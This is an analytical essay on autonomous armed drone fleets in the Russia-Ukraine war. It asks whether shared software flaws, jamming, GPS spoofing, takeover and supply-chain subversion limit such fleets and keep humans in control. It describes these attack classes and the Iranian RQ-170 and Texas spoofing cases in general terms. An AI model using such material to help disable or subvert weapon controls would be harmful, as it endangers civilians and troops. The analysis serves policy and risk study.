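# Whether security and subversion problems limit large fleets of autonomous armed drones and keep humans in control

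## What an autonomous drone fleet is and where a human can control it

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), quotes nearly the same wording from US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons. People still write the criteria by which the weapon selects its targets, as Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, but no one chooses the particular truck or radar that it hits. In the war since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, both Russia and Ukraine have tried autonomous drones that fly into a target and explode.

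An enemy can attack these drones as it would other computers. Jamming can cut off their communications, and false signals can mislead them. An intruder might take command of them or tamper with their software before delivery, and the same flaw can be in every drone. Some people conclude that large fleets of autonomous drones will stay impractical. Others expect armed forces to keep a human in control because a human is cheaper to protect than an autonomous machine. The strength of either conclusion depends partly on what "control" means, since a person can decide one part of an attack and have no say in the rest.

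### One attack, step by step

A drone attack has seven steps: launch, search, identification, selection, approval, strike and damage assessment. One example is a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times reconstruction of the attack, which draws on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined wreckage. The reconstruction is detailed but gives only one side's account.

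Before launch, an operator chose the area by programming the drone to fly to the petrol station. On the way, the drone could hold its course by comparing its camera's view with terrain images in its memory. Near the station, it began to search for and identify targets, using onboard software that matched the view against kinds of object it had learned to recognise. Investigators who read the code said they could tell which kinds. So people had also chosen the class of target before launch, when they trained the software.

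The software then selected a target itself, most likely one of the station's propane tanks. Some other drones would have stopped at this point, because engineers can build in an approval gate, which physically or cryptographically prevents an attack until a person authorises it. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna for sending a request or receiving an answer. It went on to attack but, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, failed to get round a nearby building and exploded short of its target, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

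The drone had no transmitter to send back a picture, so its operators had to learn the result some other way. Assessing the result still matters for control because, as Scharre notes, people who cannot correct a weapon in flight can correct it before its next mission. The drones at Zaporizhzhia came in waves, so operators may have had a chance to make corrections between them.

A person can control an attack by choosing the area, the class of target or the individual target, or by aborting the strike. Operators usually choose the area and class before launch. Jamming can't undo those choices because they don't depend on a radio link, but operators can't use them to respond to later changes, such as a bus driving into the area. An operator who picks the target from live video, or who can abort the strike, might notice the bus, but needs a working link to the drone at that moment.

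### In, on and out of the loop

Scharre, a researcher on military technology, sorts autonomous systems by the kind of control that a person has over them:

- *Human in the loop*: the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval before it continues. For a weapon, that means approval before each attack.
- *Human on the loop*: the machine, once activated, carries on by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
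- *Human out of the loop*: no person can watch the machine and intervene in time.

The three types differ in how much time passes between a machine starting to go wrong and a person being able to correct it. Scharre uses a thermostat as an example. An owner who is away from the house is out of the loop and learns only on returning whether the heating worked properly. If the owner can monitor the thermostat and change its setting by phone, the owner is on the loop.

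A drone can move between the types just as easily. Scharre imagines two versions of a drone that hunts radars, one with a human in the loop and one without. Suppose one drone can work both ways. In the first setting, it finds a radar, transmits a picture and circles until an officer approves the attack. The officer then changes the setting, and the drone attacks radars on its own while the officer watches the video and can press an abort button. If the drone then flies into jamming, the video freezes and the button stops working. The human is now out of the loop, although nobody on the drone's own side chose this.

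The drone's airframe, camera and software were the same throughout. If the jamming had begun while the drone was still circling for approval, the outcome would have depended on whether its designers had decided, long before, that it should hold fire or carry on alone after losing its link.

Knowing which of the three types a system belongs to also gives us little information about the quality of human control. Scharre compares the human on the loop with the occupant of a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed. If that person is not paying attention, a steering wheel gives "merely the illusion of control". A human in the loop can also fail, by approving whatever appears on the screen. Scharre treats approval as a safeguard only if the person has enough information to make an informed decision.

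### Drones, fleets and swarms

Most armed drones in Ukraine are remotely piloted. Typically they are FPV (first-person-view) drones, small craft that a pilot steers into the target by live video. If a drone has terminal guidance, a person chooses the target and onboard software steers the last stretch, which Breaking Defense (2025) puts at 100 to 1,000 metres. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, recounts in Salon that in November 2025 a Ukrainian FPV drone lost its link on the way to what was probably a Russian tank and struck it anyway. The operator had already chosen the target. An autonomous drone also chooses the target itself.

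| | Remotely piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the attack | A person | A person | A person |
| Class of target | A person, from live video | A person, from live video | People, beforehand, through training and settings |
| Individual target | A person | A person | Software |
| Steering at the end | A person | Software | Software |
| Abort | A person, while the link holds | A person, while the link holds | A person, only if on the loop |

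"Uncrewed" vehicles include remotely controlled ones as well as autonomous ones. In April 2026 Ukraine announced that it had captured a Russian position with ground robots and drones and no infantry. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* compares this with a similar operation in December 2024, in which people steered the ground robots by remote control, according to CSIS.

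Terminal guidance is closer to autonomy, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Russia's Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone, carries a machine-vision module called Seeker. LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026) describes the module as able to recognise and follow ground targets by itself at the end of the flight, while McAuliffe describes the Geran's seeker as taking over after an operator has selected the target. The same camera and computer would work for either. The investigators at Zaporizhzhia gave so much weight to the missing antennas because nobody can pick a drone's target in flight if no signal can reach it. Somebody may still have picked the target before launch. McAuliffe doubts that the quadcopters Ukraine reportedly used near Bakhmut two years earlier were fully autonomous, as some people called them, because other reports said they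 were flying a programmed route.

A fleet is a large number of drones that share software, keys, suppliers or commands, whether or not they coordinate in flight. A swarm is a group of drones that exchange information in flight and adjust their behaviour to one another. About six drones flew together at Zaporizhzhia and none was transmitting by radio, so they belonged to a fleet but probably did not form a swarm. In early 2025 CSIS found swarming in Ukraine only in small-scale experiments. Shared flaws are a concern even without swarms, because a drone with a single warhead can make only one fatal mistake, but many drones with the same flaw can each make it.

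In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine produces 10 million drones a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). NATO's deputy commander gave a figure of 5 million for 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *Ukraine will build 5M drones in 2026. NATO must learn how*), while Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026) gives 6 to 7 million for FPV drones alone. For Russia, TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* cites Ukrainian intelligence estimates of 1.2 to 1.8 million a year. Very few of these drones select their own targets, though nobody has a reliable count. McAuliffe thinks that drones with any AI targeting or guidance are a small percentage of the millions in use. The last firm figure, from CSIS, is 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among nearly 2 million in 2024, about half of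 one percent, and most AI guidance at that time only steered the final approach. Terminal guidance has probably spread since, because a module for it costs as little as 50 to 100 dollars. Drones that choose their own targets were still in combat trials in the summer of 2026.

### What a drone depends on

Each thing that a drone needs in order to work is also a place where its security can fail.

The *radio link* carries video to the operator and commands back. *Satellite navigation* gives the drone its position. Both depend on outside signals, and UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes how electronic warfare in Ukraine disrupts the two together. Designers have responded with equipment that resists jamming or replaces the outside signal. According to CNN Portugal's *Nova ameaça contra a Ucrânia* (2026), the Gerbera, a cheap Russian drone that served mainly as a decoy until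 Russia gave it terminal guidance in 2026, now carries a jam-resistant satellite antenna and an inertial unit, which works out position from the drone's own movements. Other drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, so they no longer need the satellite but do need a clear view and an accurate set of pictures.

That makes the *sensors*, above all the camera, more important as autonomy grows. According to CSIS, bad weather, camouflage and fast-moving targets still defeat them. The *onboard model* is the trained software that turns the camera's image into a label such as "truck" or "fuel tank". Such models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

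CSIS notes that recognition software needs a constant supply of fresh battlefield data as an enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. The software therefore needs frequent *software updates*, and an update that reaches the whole fleet can carry a fault to every drone. *Keys* are the secret numbers that encrypt a drone's messages and software and prove that a command or an update comes from its owner. Ukrainian firms encrypt their onboard software so that Russia cannot easily copy it from a captured drone. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the Russian makers of the Zaporizhzhia drone left its recognition code unencrypted, so investigators could read it and Ukraine learned what the drones were looking for.

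The *suppliers* are last on this list but act first. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia denies selling it in Russia but told reporters that resellers offer it widely and that the company cannot trace each device. The V2U, another Russian drone that can select its own targets, combines an Intel wireless adapter, a Sony sensor and a Swiss microcontroller with Chinese motors and batteries, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. An army that buys parts this way knows little about who handled them.

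### Accident, interference and subversion

Suppose an autonomous drone destroys one of its own army's trucks. The wreck would look the same whether the cause was an accident, outside interference or subversion. It was an accident if the model mistook the truck for an enemy vehicle. It was interference if the enemy sent a false navigation signal that made the drone search on the wrong side of the front. It was subversion if someone at a supplier had altered the model months earlier to treat this army's trucks as targets. Subversion here means a hidden change to a weapon, its software or its chain of command that makes the weapon serve someone other than its rightful commander.

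Software can fail without an enemy attacking it. Scharre recounts that the onboard computers of eight American F-22 fighters shut down as the planes crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everybody knew where the line was, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there. Scharre also cites rates of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code across the software industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 after rigorous testing. Even at the lowest rate, a program of 20 million lines, roughly the size of the F-35 fighter's, would contain 2,000 errors.

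Interference can mean jamming, which overwhelms a signal; spoofing, which supplies a false one; or a takeover, in which an outsider gains command. Two hackers demonstrated a takeover in 2015 when they remotely seized the steering, brakes and transmission of cars on the road. Scharre adds that an enemy who has learned to predict a weapon's behavior can, without any access to the machine, arrange the scene so that the weapon does the wrong thing.

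Such an outsider usually has to reach a drone during the fighting, through its antenna or camera, and often has to repeat the attack for each drone. Someone who subverts a fleet can tamper with it in peacetime, at a factory or on an update server, and wait. Encryption will not expose the change if it was delivered under a valid key. If the chain of command is corrupted, the drones may be working as designed and will still carry out a usurper's orders.

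## The argument from shared failure, premise by premise

An attacker who gets into one drone can spoil one mission. An attacker who gets into software that 10,000 drones share may be able to spoil 10,000. Many doubts about autonomous fleets come down to that difference, though few people who voice them write out every step. Written out, the argument has five premises, the last of which is a prediction:

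1. *Copies share flaws.* Drones with the same software, keys or parts have the same weaknesses, so one cause can make many of them fail together.
2. *Adversaries will look for those flaws.* A weakness that works against every copy repays a long search.
3. *Nobody can remove the flaws at an acceptable cost.* Testing and inspection find some of them, but an army can't afford to find them all.
4. *A human check limits the damage and costs less to protect.* A person who must approve each attack can refuse, and an army can guard that person's control more cheaply than it can secure a machine that decides alone.
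5. *Armed forces will therefore keep the human.*

The premises about flaws give an army reasons to distrust a fleet that attacks by itself, but it could respond by buying artillery instead of putting a human in the loop. Human control is the remedy only if a person would actually stop the damage and if protecting that person's control is cheaper. Either of these claims could be true without the other.

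### Three conclusions and what would refute them

The most sweeping conclusion is that large autonomous fleets are impractical, so armies will never field them or will give them up after trying. One army could refute this by keeping thousands of autonomous drones in regular use for months, against an enemy that could attack their software and signals, and then ordering more. A trial would not be enough to refute it. The Zaporizhzhia attack shows that the technology exists, but not that an army can rely on it at scale.

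A more modest conclusion is that fleets will stay limited in size or role. An army might let only a few hundred drones run the same software, or send autonomous drones only to places where it has no troops. This conclusion would be refuted if fleets grew without such limits and hunted over ground where both sides' vehicles mix. Evidence in its favour is harder to interpret, because a limit supports the argument only if fear of shared failure caused it. Autonomous drones are rare in 2026, but software that fails in fog would keep them rare even if nobody had ever hacked one.

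Almost nothing could refute the weakest conclusion, that a human remains at some step. In *Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that people still have to load, fuel and launch a drone that makes its own decision to kill, and to point it towards the enemy. The conclusion is worth testing only if it names the step, and the useful version is that a person will approve each attack or be able to abort it. Armies would refute that version by routinely letting drones attack with neither safeguard, especially where they had a working link and chose not to use it.

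### Ten thousand drones

Suppose an army sends out 10,000 drones, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target. If the failures are independent, about 10 drones will fail, and the chance of more than 30 failing is less than one in ten million. The number of failures is predictable enough that officers can plan for it.

Now suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a flaw in their shared software makes all the drones fail. The average is still 10 failures per battle (10,000 × 1/1,000), but in 999 battles out of 1,000 nothing goes wrong, and in the remaining one all 10,000 drones attack the wrong targets. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically fall from the average, rises from about 3 drones to about 316.

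The army could instead divide the fleet into 20 batches of 500 that have nothing in common, each with its own 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. The chance that at least one batch fails is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent. That is about 20 times the uniform fleet's chance of failure, but each failure affects only 500 drones. The chance that two or more batches fail is about 1 in 5,300.

| 10,000 drones | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one failure | Drones lost to one flaw |
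|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | Almost certain | 1 |
| One flaw shared by all | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 20 separate batches of 500 | 10 | About 2% | 500 |

An army that can absorb losing 500 drones but not 10,000 should prefer the batches, even though the average loss is the same in all three cases and batches will fail more often.

The batches have to be truly separate. Suppose they use different software but the same satellite receiver, which accounts for a tenth of the original risk. The whole fleet then still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing together, a tenth of what it was before the fleet was divided.

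No army would know the real probability. Scharre recalls that the physicist Richard Feynman, examining the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, found estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle that ran from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The risk also depends on what the probability describes. If it is the chance that the software contains a flaw, 1,000 days of fighting without a failure offer some reassurance. If the flaw is certainly there and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being triggered each day, the chance of disaster within 1,000 days is about 63 percent.

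An enemy makes these numbers worse. Accidental failures happen at random times, but an enemy who has found a flaw can wait until all 10,000 drones are in the air, so a long period without failures proves little. The flaw is also worth more to the enemy when more drones share it. If defeating one drone is worth $1,000, defeating 10,000 is worth $10 million. Slashdot's *What Will Happen When Killer Robots Get Hijacked?* quotes a MarketWatch columnist who made the point informally in 2018, saying a hacker would release a virus to infect every unit in contact with a robot rather than hijack just that one. Such a virus can spread only between machines that communicate, so drones flying in radio silence can't infect each other in flight, though they may have received the same bad update before launch.

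### Damage potential and mass fratricide

Scharre's 2016 report supplies the reasoning behind most of the premises. Its central idea is damage potential, the amount of damage a failing weapon could do before a person could correct it. This depends on the hazard of the weapon's task and on the time between failure and correction. Scharre gives no formula, but a fair approximation is the harm the weapon does per hour times the hours until somebody stops it. If a drone with six missiles fires four an hour at the wrong targets, an officer who stops it after half an hour limits the damage to two missiles. If nobody can reach it, it fires all six.

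To show how much control matters, Scharre imagines the same targeting fault in two real anti-radar weapons and in both versions of the imaginary radar-hunting drone:

- The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew has chosen. It has little time or space in which to find a wrong target, and the crew can decline to fire another.
- The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself on impact, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It is likelier to find a wrong target but can hit only one. Its operators can stop launching Harpies, though they may be unable to recall those already in the air.
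- The reusable drone with a human in the loop searches just as widely, but an officer who sees it pick a friendly radar can refuse the shot and ground it.
- The same drone with no human in the loop might stay up for 8 to 24 hours and attack one wrong target after another until it had no missiles left.

An army also has to consider the total damage that all the weapons of one type it has in operation could do, because a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Hacking, an enemy's trick, an odd feature of the surroundings or a software error could lead to what Scharre calls mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons turn on their own side. Scharre compares a weapon that stops obeying to a mad guard dog. Even if a fleet of such weapons never fired a wrong shot, its owners might have to keep their own troops out of the area.

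People also kill their own side by mistake, and Scharre allows that they may do so more often than a machine would. But thousands of soldiers across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to all make the same mistake in the same way. In the worked example, soldiers resemble the 10,000 drones that fail independently, and identical machines resemble the fleet with one shared flaw. An autonomous fleet could therefore have a lower average error rate than soldiers and still be more dangerous.

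One of Scharre's cases shows how a human check can prevent a mistaken strike. On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American F-15E launched a camera-guided weapon at the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clear enough to show the crew what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer steering the weapon turned it into an empty field. The recording later showed a church but nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar. A weapon that attacked its assigned coordinates would have hit the church. Diverting the weapon depended on a working video link and an officer who had only one weapon to steer.

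### Normal accidents

Scharre doubts that better testing would remove the danger. He relies on the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s to explain disasters in nuclear plants and other hazardous systems. Perrow argued that serious accidents are rare but inevitable, and in that sense "normal", in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), by the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, explains that tight coupling means there is no slack between the parts, so what happens in one directly affects the next. UNIDIR expects autonomous weapons to be both complex and tightly coupled.

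The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so no water got through. A repair tag covered the light that would have shown the valve was closed. Then a relief valve stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Each fault was simple and preventable, but nobody had predicted that they would occur together.

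Rare events also become likely with enough exposure. Scharre points out that weapons in a large campaign could meet friendly units millions of times. If they had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking at each meeting, they would attack friendly forces hundreds of times.

The theory fits swarms better than some other drone fleets, because each drone in a swarm reacts to its neighbours, so an error can spread from one to the next much as it spread through the reactor. Two opposing swarms might also trigger each other's attacks. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by nearly 10 percent within minutes, at least partly because automated trading programs were reacting to one another. Stock exchanges now have "circuit breakers" that halt trading after a steep fall. No outside authority can halt a war this way, so Scharre proposes human approval as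 the circuit breaker, because it puts a break between one attack and the next.

If drones exchange no signals, one drone's mistake can't cause another's. The danger is then closer to that at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, when a single tsunami more than 40 feet high came over the plant's 30-foot walls and disabled 12 of its 13 backup generators. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one event disables several machines that seemed independent. Perrow's theory explains why flaws survive testing in complicated machines, but the case against a fleet of simple drones that don't communicate depends more on how alike the drones are.

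### Finding and fixing the flaws

The premise that nobody can remove the flaws at an acceptable cost is partly a claim about money. Scharre notes that NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's code to zero by having teams of engineers work through it. But the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines of code, and Scharre considers the method unworkable for programs with many millions. A small drone may need far less code than a fighter jet, but engineers train its recognition model on examples and cannot check the result line by line.

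Some organisations do run dangerous machines with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After losing the submarine *Thresher* in 1963, it began a programme called SUBSAFE, which controls design, materials, construction and testing. Forty years later, an admiral told Congress that the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that every military service in every country could copy this discipline. Drone makers would find it especially hard, because they change their designs often, sell at low prices and face an enemy looking for their mistakes.

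Still, an army can use imperfect software if the risk of shared failure is low enough to accept, and people have long disagreed about how hard that is to achieve. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought the drones of 2013 were "pretty soft" and perhaps open to hacking, but expected this to change as soon as somebody developed real countermeasures against them.

Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, made a fuller reply on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2017. He argued that greater autonomy would not make weapons less secure than much of the technology that armies and the public already rely on. Fighter jets and power plants contain computers too. Someone who altered the target coordinates in a guided bomb could already kill many civilians, but this seldom happens because military equipment is generally well protected against tampering and hard to get access to.

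The reply is stronger for jets and guided bombs than for cheap drones like the one at Zaporizhzhia, which had a civilian computer and unencrypted code. Drones also fall into enemy hands all the time, so the enemy can study a copy at leisure. Bogosian's comparison still shows that shared flaws are not unique to autonomous weapons. Armies have accepted that risk in other equipment for decades without going back to weapons without computers.

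### Whether a human would stop the damage

Fleets that need human approval to attack also run shared software. Their drones have common radios and autopilots, and their operators may all use the same app. Human approval can prevent wrong attacks, but it can't keep the drones flying if a bad update disables them all. An army that mainly fears losing its fleet on the day of an offensive therefore gains little from keeping a human in the loop.

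Even against wrong attacks, the check works only if the operators' mistakes differ from the machine's. Suppose a shared flaw makes 10,000 drones each label a friendly truck as an enemy one. If operators judge independently and catch nine in ten of these mistakes, about 1,000 wrong attacks go ahead, and fewer if the first losses alert everyone else. But if the flaw also alters the picture on the operators' screens, they may approve nearly all the attacks. Operators can fail even when the picture is unaltered. In 2003, the crew of an American Patriot air-defence battery accepted its computer's mistaken label and approved shooting down a British jet.

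Scharre sees a related weakness in remote supervision. A sailor can cut the power to a malfunctioning gun by hand, but someone supervising a distant drone can stop it only through software. One intrusion could both start the wrong attacks and disable the command that would stop them. UNIDIR goes further and suggests that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm. It cites aerospace research in which greater autonomy sometimes gave operators more to keep track of and left them understanding less of what the machine was doing, so they struggled to step in when time was short.

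A false order can also deceive many soldiers at once. Scharre expects soldiers to resist crude ones. Troops who heard a radio order to attack friendly forces might well take it for an enemy ruse, and they might dismiss target coordinates that turned out to be their own base. Bogosian's account of artillery, written to make a point about moral responsibility, shows why a plausible false order is harder to catch. An observer requests fire on a position, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates for risks to civilians and friendly troops, and the gun crew receives an angle and fires without assessing the target itself. If the centre's map is wrong, every gun in the battery will hit the same wrong place.

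So human variety protects an army only when people have separate information and the freedom to act on it. Ten operators who each watch a different video feed provide ten checks, but gun crews who all fire on one set of coordinates add nothing to the check made at the fire direction centre.

Bogosian also argued that machines might one day become as hard to fool as soldiers, because a weapon that reasoned as well as the people it replaced would be just as suspicious of strange and apparently unlawful orders. That suspicion might protect it from a simple hack, but 10,000 copies of one reasoning system would still tend to be fooled by the same lie, because their suspicions would vary less than soldiers' do.

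### Drones with one warhead

Most drones in Ukraine carry one warhead, fly briefly and never come back, unlike the large reusable aircraft that worried Scharre most. By Scharre's reasoning, their damage potential is low, because each can make only one wrong attack and an army can stop launching them. This is the most serious objection to applying the 2016 argument to the fleets of 2026.

The damage from a shared flaw depends on the pace of launches and on how soon someone notices the problem. Suppose an army launches 10,000 autonomous drones evenly over 24 hours, or about 417 an hour, and each flies for half an hour. A shared flaw takes effect at noon, and officers need an hour to notice it and stop the launches. About 208 drones are already in the air at noon, and another 417 take off before the order to stop. Stopping the launches limits the damage to about 625 spoiled attacks, roughly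 6 percent of the day's planned total, without anyone having to approve individual targets.

If the army launches all 10,000 drones together, it will have none left to hold back when it discovers a failure. Slow detection has much the same effect, and it is likely with drones that send no data back, like those at Zaporizhzhia. An army that learned of its mistakes a day late would already have launched that day's whole supply.

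The argument therefore applies poorly to small drones that arrive a few at a time, even when they choose their own targets. It applies best to massed attacks, which are also the main reason an army would want a large autonomous fleet. This supports the conclusion that fleets will stay limited in size or role more than the claim that they are impractical. An army could avoid the worst outcome by sending its drones in waves and checking the results of each, although it would give up some surprise.

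### Whether armies would keep the human

Scharre recommends keeping a human in the loop wherever communications allow, but he does not predict that armies will do so. He concludes that the military need for an autonomous weapon would have to be very great to justify the risk. He also concedes that weaker armies, and states fighting for survival, may logically take bigger risks. Ukraine has been in that position since 2022. Its commanders may accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of disastrous failure if the alternative is a steady loss of ground.

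Insecurity can also be a reason to remove the human. The approval gate needs a communications link, which an enemy can jam or break into. Scharre considers whether an army might cut the link on purpose to keep hackers out and calls that "a strange choice". Cutting it leaves other ways in, such as an infected memory stick during maintenance, and the army loses its means of regaining control. A successful intrusion could also do more harm if the aircraft is autonomous. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, which made a short version of the same case in 2015, notes that a hijacker has to reproduce the controls of a remotely piloted aircraft to use it, but only has to change the general instructions of an autonomous one. These are good reasons not to cut a working link, but they matter less to an army whose links are already failing under jamming, because it has little control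 left to lose.

Bogosian returned to the subject in *On AI weapons* (2019), posted under the forum name kbog. Bogosian found no compelling reason to oppose autonomous weapons and complained that critics paid too much attention to accidents and too little to who would control the weapons in a domestic struggle for power. The following year Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned against such weapons, took the other side in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. Aguirre had the impression that many effective altruists were sceptical of the issue, but had not seen their argument in writing, although Bogosian had already published it twice.

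A decision to keep humans in the loop may not last. When LessWrong commenters discussed how a country could secretly build an army of autonomous drones, one said it could build ordinary drones and upgrade the software at the last minute. If human approval is only a setting in that software, an army could require it for years and then drop the requirement from every drone overnight.

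## Interference from outside: jamming, false signals and takeover

Interference with a drone's signals or sensors can have four outcomes:

- *Loss*: the drone crashes, or flies on without attacking anything.
- *Misdirection*: the drone goes to the wrong place.
- *Misidentification*: the drone mistakes some other object for its target, or fails to recognise the target.
- *Takeover*: an outsider gains command of the drone.

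Loss and misdirection are far more common in war than takeover, which is what people who worry about hijacked robots usually have in mind. The argument from shared failure holds only if attacks can scale from one drone to a fleet. The attacks behind the four outcomes differ in how well they scale and in whether removing the human makes them easier.

| Outcome | Can one attack affect many drones? | Effect of more autonomy |
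|---|---|---|
| Loss | Yes, every drone in range that needs the same signal | Harder, if the drone can navigate without the signal |
| Misdirection | Yes, every drone in range that accepts the false signal | Harder, if the drone can check its position by camera, but nobody may notice the error |
| Misidentification | Yes, if the drones share a recognition model, though the enemy must prepare each object | Easier, because no person looks at the target |
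| Takeover | Only if the drones share keys or a control station | Harder, and impossible by radio if the drone has no receiver for commands |

### Takeover

In the best-known breach of an armed drone, revealed in 2009, insurgents in Iraq intercepted video from American Predators. *The Vulnerable Architecture of Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi, 2017) explains that the video was unencrypted and that the insurgents captured hours of it with a program costing $25.95. They could see what the Americans were watching, but they could not steer the aircraft or fire their missiles.

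An interception like this is easy to repeat across a fleet, since every drone with the same unencrypted link is exposed. The risk comes with human control, because the operator needs video from the drone and an enemy can watch it too. Encryption removes most of the danger. Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi thought an intruder might also replace the operator's video with other footage, but they found no recorded case.

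Iran may have come closer to a takeover in December 2011, when it captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret American stealth drone. Iran said it had fed the drone false coordinates until it landed on Iranian soil. American officials blamed a malfunction, and many specialists doubted that Iran had the skill. Richard Langley, an expert on satellite navigation, thought this was theoretically possible, because a receiver that loses the encrypted military signal may fall back on the civilian one, which outsiders can imitate. Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi call the Iranian account an allegation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) repeats it as fact but adds no evidence that would settle the dispute.

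Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin showed in June 2012 that false GPS signals can move a drone. At White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, they sent imitation signals to a small helicopter drone hovering several hundred metres away. Its navigation system registered a climb that had not happened, so the drone descended to correct it, and a safety pilot had to step in. Kerns and colleagues, who described the work in *Unmanned aircraft capture and control via GPS spoofing* (2014), count a drone as "captured" once the attacker can dictate the position and speed that it calculates for itself. Such an attacker could bring an aircraft down in the wrong country, as Iran said it did, but could not order it to release a weapon.

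Documented takeovers in war are very rare. Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi's table of attacks on large drones lists intercepted video, the alleged Iranian spoofing and a virus that recorded keystrokes at an American control centre, but no confirmed case of an outsider commanding an armed drone. Ukrainian records since then include thousands of Russian drones that went astray, but no takeovers. That absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the daily counts have no category for takeovers and an army that had learned to commandeer enemy drones would want to keep it quiet. But there is also a technical reason to expect takeovers to be rarer than misdirection. An attacker can misdirect a drone by imitating a public signal, but usually has to defeat the drone's encryption or obtain its keys to command it.

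Takeovers are easier to demonstrate on consumer drones, which have rudimentary security according to Zeniewski's *UAVs at crossroads of modern warfare and cyber security*. Larger military drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper and the Turkish TB2 generally have robust encryption and secure links. A laboratory attack on a consumer quadcopter can therefore show that a kind of attack is physically possible, and perhaps how much equipment it takes, but not how often it would work on a Reaper whose position, software and keys the attacker doesn't know.

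The cheap attack drones used in Ukraine fall between these cases, and research tends to overlook them. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, limit their survey to civilian off-the-shelf models. Boulianne Gobeil and Antebi cover only aircraft heavier than 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) because, they argue, elaborate protection would spoil the advantages of small, inexpensive ones. That reasoning made more sense when an army flew a few small drones for reconnaissance than it does when small drones carry warheads and number in the millions. The laboratory results may apply better to small drones with civilian computers and receivers than to a Reaper.

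### Misdirection by the thousand

Ukraine's main targets for misdirection are Shaheds, long-range Russian attack drones of Iranian design that ordinarily fly to coordinates set before launch. A false satellite signal shifts the position that the drone calculates, so it corrects its course towards the wrong place. Euronews (2024) explains that Ukraine reports a drone as "lost" if air defences did not shoot it down and it did not reach its target. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* (2024) compares two nights in late 2024, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *May 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2025) covers ten weeks of the following spring:

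| Period | Launched | Shot down | "Lost" | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2024 | 105 | 78 | 23 | 22% |
| Night of 1–2 December 2024 | 110 | 52 | 50 | 45% |
| 1 March–12 May 2025 | 7,974 | At least 4,188 | 2,785 | 35% |

Interference did not cause all these losses. Russia launches many decoys alongside the armed drones, which makes the totals hard to interpret. Any large batch of cheap aircraft will also include some that fail on their own. According to ABC News (2024), Ukraine's air force attributed the growing number of drones that went off course only partly to its electronic warfare.

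Some strays crossed into Belarus. Hajun, a Belarusian monitoring group, counted 9 in July 2024, 12 in August, 29 in September, 49 in October, 151 in November and 145 in December (Espreso, 2025). Of these 395 drones, 196 (about half) flew on into Ukraine or Russia, 189 disappeared, and 10 crashed or fell to air defences in Belarus and Latvia.

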